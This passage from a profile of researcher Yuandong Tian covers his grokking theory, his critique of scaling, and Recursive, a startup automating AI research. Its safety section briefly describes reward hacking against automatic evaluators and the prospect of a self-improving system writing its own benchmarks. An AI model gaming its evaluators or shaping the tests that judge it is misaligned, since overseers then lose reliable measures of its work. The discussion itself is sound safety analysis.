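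His main evidence that better methods exist is that people learn from much less data. He estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, while a language model trains on 10 trillion or more, a factor of 1,000. For Behemoth, which Meta reportedly trained on more than 30 trillion, the factor would be over 3,000.

Ten billion is a high estimate if it counts only words. Reaching it would take about 360 tokens a minute, roughly the speed of silent reading, without a break for 16 hours a day over 80 years. The gap is probably wider than he suggests for language alone.

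But the comparison leaves out much of what people learn from. Children see and handle things, and they find out at once when they have guessed wrong. Evolution has presumably also given the brain a head start. Counting all this would narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot, although people born blind or deaf take in much less through their senses and are no less intelligent. A model also knows far more facts and languages than any person. So the factor of 1,000 is decent evidence that more efficient learning is possible, but a poor guide to how much data a better method would save.

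### The grokking paper

Tian's alternative to scaling is to work out how networks learn. He attempted this in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, which he first posted in September 2025, a month before the layoffs. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones, then, after much more training, suddenly generalizes and gets the new ones right too.

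Researchers often study this with clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit M. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. They show the network some of the possible pairs of numbers with their answers and test it on the rest.

Tian's networks have a hidden layer, which turns the input into features, and an output layer, which turns the features into an answer. At first the features are random, and the hidden layer barely changes because the gradient that reaches it is mostly noise. Only the output layer learns. It finds a combination of the random features that fits the training examples, which amounts to memorizing them.

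Once the output layer fits the examples, the gradient begins to carry information about the right answers. Each node in the hidden layer then learns separately, changing its weights w to increase a quantity that Tian calls the energy:

E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here X is the training inputs, σ is the node's nonlinear function and Ỹ is the correct answers with their average subtracted. Roughly, the energy is high when the node's output varies with the right answer. The peaks of the energy are the features the network can learn. In clock arithmetic each peak is a wave of a single frequency, which suits numbers that wrap around and works equally well for pairs the network has never seen. In the last stage the nodes start to influence each other. Nodes with similar features repel each other, and the gradient directs learning toward features that are still missing.

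The theory explains why grokking often depends on weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps parameters small. Without the penalty, the output layer can fit the examples perfectly, so no error remains to train the hidden layer. Tian tested this with M = 71, training on 2,016 of the 5,041 possible pairs. The network generalized with weight decay but not without it.

He also proved how much data is needed to learn the useful features. For clock arithmetic, a random sample of about M log M of the M² possible pairs is enough to preserve the peaks. With M = 1,000, that is roughly 7,000 of the 1,000,000 pairs.

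The theorem gives the rate of growth but leaves out a constant, so 7,000 is not an exact requirement. In one experiment with M = 127, Tian used 3,225 examples, about five times M log M. The network reached a general solution with small training steps but memorized the examples with large ones, so this amount seems to have been close to the minimum needed to generalize. If the same multiple applied at M = 1,000, the network would need around 36,000 examples, still less than 4% of the pairs. The examples also need to vary, because if they all have the same answer, the network can only memorize them.

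The work led Tian to a practical improvement that an engineer could also have found by trial and error. According to his analysis, random starting values in the output layer add noise to the early gradient, so he tried starting them at zero. In deeper networks with little data, this cut training from about 1,000 passes over the examples to 100 in the best case.

None of this shows that large language models could learn from far less data. The main proofs cover two-layer networks and group arithmetic, a family of problems that includes clock arithmetic, and Tian only outlines how they might extend to deeper networks. One exact rule covers every example in these problems, but no such rule covers language. A language model has to memorize a lot, because it can't work out facts such as a stranger's birthday from other examples. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), a paper by other theorists,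 cites Tian's paper as published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

### How he thinks research should work

Tian values insight over trial and error. A lab with enough GPUs can try hundreds of variations and keep whichever scores best, but it may not learn why that one worked or whether it will still be the best in a larger model. He also wants the same person to have both research and engineering skills. This makes sense given his time on Llama 4, where he says bugs led people to misread experiments. Someone who can both design a test and debug the code is less likely to mistake a programming error for a bad idea.

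Tian prefers small teams because they have less friction. Wang's official reason for the October layoffs was similar, so Tian objected more to whom Meta dismissed than to the size of its teams.

Tian believes that research freedom will survive in scattered groups even as the largest companies concentrate on products. That seems right for theory, which can be studied on tiny networks like those in his grokking paper. A small group would probably find it harder to test an idea on a frontier model. Limited compute had already caused conflict even inside Meta, which had far more than most.

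### Joining Recursive

In June 2026 Tian said he had nearly decided on his next step by the time of his first interview, the previous autumn. According to the published summary of his November interview with Silicon Valley 101, he already held an offer when the layoffs came. That offer may have come from Recursive's founders, which would be consistent with both statements, but he could also have turned down an offer from elsewhere to join them. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) described the company as four months old in mid-May, which puts its founding around January, after both the layoffs and the November interview.

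The company suits several of his stated preferences. It had fewer than 30 employees at launch, and its founders include academic researchers and people who had run engineering teams. As a co-founder, he presumably has more say over the research than he had on Llama 4.

Recursive launched publicly on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Greycroft and GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, led the investment, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, is the chief executive. His seven co-founders are Tian, Caiming Xiong, Tim Shi, Jeff Clune, Josh Tobin (formerly of OpenAI), Tim Rocktäschel (a professor at University College London who had worked at Google DeepMind) and Alexey Dosovitskiy (who helped invent the Vision Transformer, an influential design for image recognition). GV and The Next Web list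 Tian only as a co-founder, so it is unclear which parts of the work he leads.

The founders argue that AI consists of code and can now write code, so it should be able to improve itself. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* gives the first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" that would initially work on AI research. (The Next Web has "50,000 doctors".) In a conference talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) described the eventual aim as a "Eureka machine" that would come up with nearly all of humanity's future inventions.

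The system proposes a change, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. Clune and four Recursive employees had earlier helped build a similar system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions and keeps promising ones as starting points for more edits.

On 28 July Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive had agreed to spend $410 million over several years on Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. Dina (2026) pointed out that this was about two-thirds of the money Recursive had raised. Recursive had around 25 employees, so the deal came to more than $16 million of computing per person. Socher said the company was "less about headcount and more about agent count" and expected the deal to be one of its smallest in the next few years.

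### Published results

Recursive published its first results on 11 June, and Amazon's announcement described them as new records on three benchmarks. The margins on two of them were as follows:

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model on a small compute budget | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
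| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set error as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |

Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The third benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, concerns GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations.

Both margins in the table are a little under 3%, but the NanoChat one is more useful. The new method reached the old record's error 1.3 times as fast, which would save substantial time if it carried over to large models. On the speedrun, the system cut 2.2 seconds from a record that people had spent two years lowering. Socher said it had outperformed "years of human optimization", which is true of the final time but can make the margin sound larger than it is.

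Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* explains that these tasks suit automation because they have clear metrics and fairly little random variation. Much AI research has neither. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs in which 18 frontier models worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, some for as long as eight days. Prime Intellect said it had no strong conviction that methods found this way would scale or that anyone would use them in real training.

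In mid-October Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a survey of self-improvement startups, said that Recursive had not yet produced verifiable research results. This is overstated, since Recursive had released material from its June runs for others to inspect. Huxiu's claim that no company had made the full self-improvement loop work is better supported. Recursive's system found faster ways to train small models, but none of the three results shows it building a more capable successor.

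Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will be able to do this without human help by the end of 2028, according to The Next Web. In July, Forkast reported that Recursive expected to release its first products in October, but Huxiu wrote on 14 October that the startups in its survey still had none.

### A critic of scaling who buys compute

Tian thinks the industry spends too much on scale, yet Recursive, the company he helped found, has put most of its money into compute. The two may be consistent, because Recursive plans to use its compute for many experiments, hoping to find a better way to train, rather than for one enormous training run, as a lab following a scaling law would. If Tian is right that current methods waste data, a single good discovery could save more compute than the search used.

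However, his own objection to scaling could also apply to the search. The easiest improvements tend to come first, and each later one may take more experiments to find. In that case, Recursive would also be spending exponentially more for steady gains. Socher expects the system's advantage to compound as it runs, but three benchmark results from a single month are too few to show whether it will.

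The company's public case for itself also sounds more like the view Tian criticizes. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Recursive Superintelligence*, places it within a trend in which machine learning replaces hand-designed systems as compute and data grow. Running thousands of experiments is also hardly the insight-led research he recommends, unless the system gets better at choosing which ones to run. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty. It considers a shortage of effective ideas the bottleneck, so it uses a program to implement and test a model's research ideas automatically, then uses the results to teach the model to have better ones.

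### Safety and human judges

Automating AI research raises a safety problem because a system that changes itself could become harder to understand with every round. Tian's answer is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. If researchers can identify what a model has learned and why, they have a better chance of catching a dangerous change before relying on it. For now, he also wants people to judge the results.

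In the grokking paper, Tian can say exactly which features his networks will learn, but those networks have two layers and do arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model. Automated research could help produce one, but it could also change models faster than interpretability researchers can study them.

Human judgment is also limited by speed. Recursive wants its few dozen employees to produce thousands of agents' worth of experiments, too many for them to examine each one closely. Automatic evaluators scored the June benchmarks, and Recursive tried to harden the evaluators against reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. GV expects the system to eventually write its own benchmarks too. It would then help set the tests used to judge whether its changes are improvements, so people would need to check the tests as carefully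 as the results.

Recursive describes its goal as safe self-improvement, and GV mentions its founders' relevant work on rainbow teaming, a method that automatically generates many kinds of hostile prompts to expose a model's weaknesses. The method helps find bad behavior but doesn't explain what causes it. Tian hopes interpretability will provide that explanation.

### His doubts about what models can do

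Tian has been skeptical that models can supply the original insight that research needs. That skepticism is now hard to defend, at least in mathematics. In his newsletter, Clark described how an AI system from Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system then improved the result twice.

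The evidence from AI research is more mixed. R&D World covered a test in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both papers. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers knew that machines had written the papers. Some of the team had said publicly that recursive self-improvement was unlikely to come soon. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting, which may have made their work look worse.

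*The Coming AI Flood* argues that people are left with purpose, an "internal impulse" to create that machines lack. The new proof doesn't refute this claim, which is about purpose rather than originality. Physical Superintelligence's researchers chose which related problems the system worked on next.
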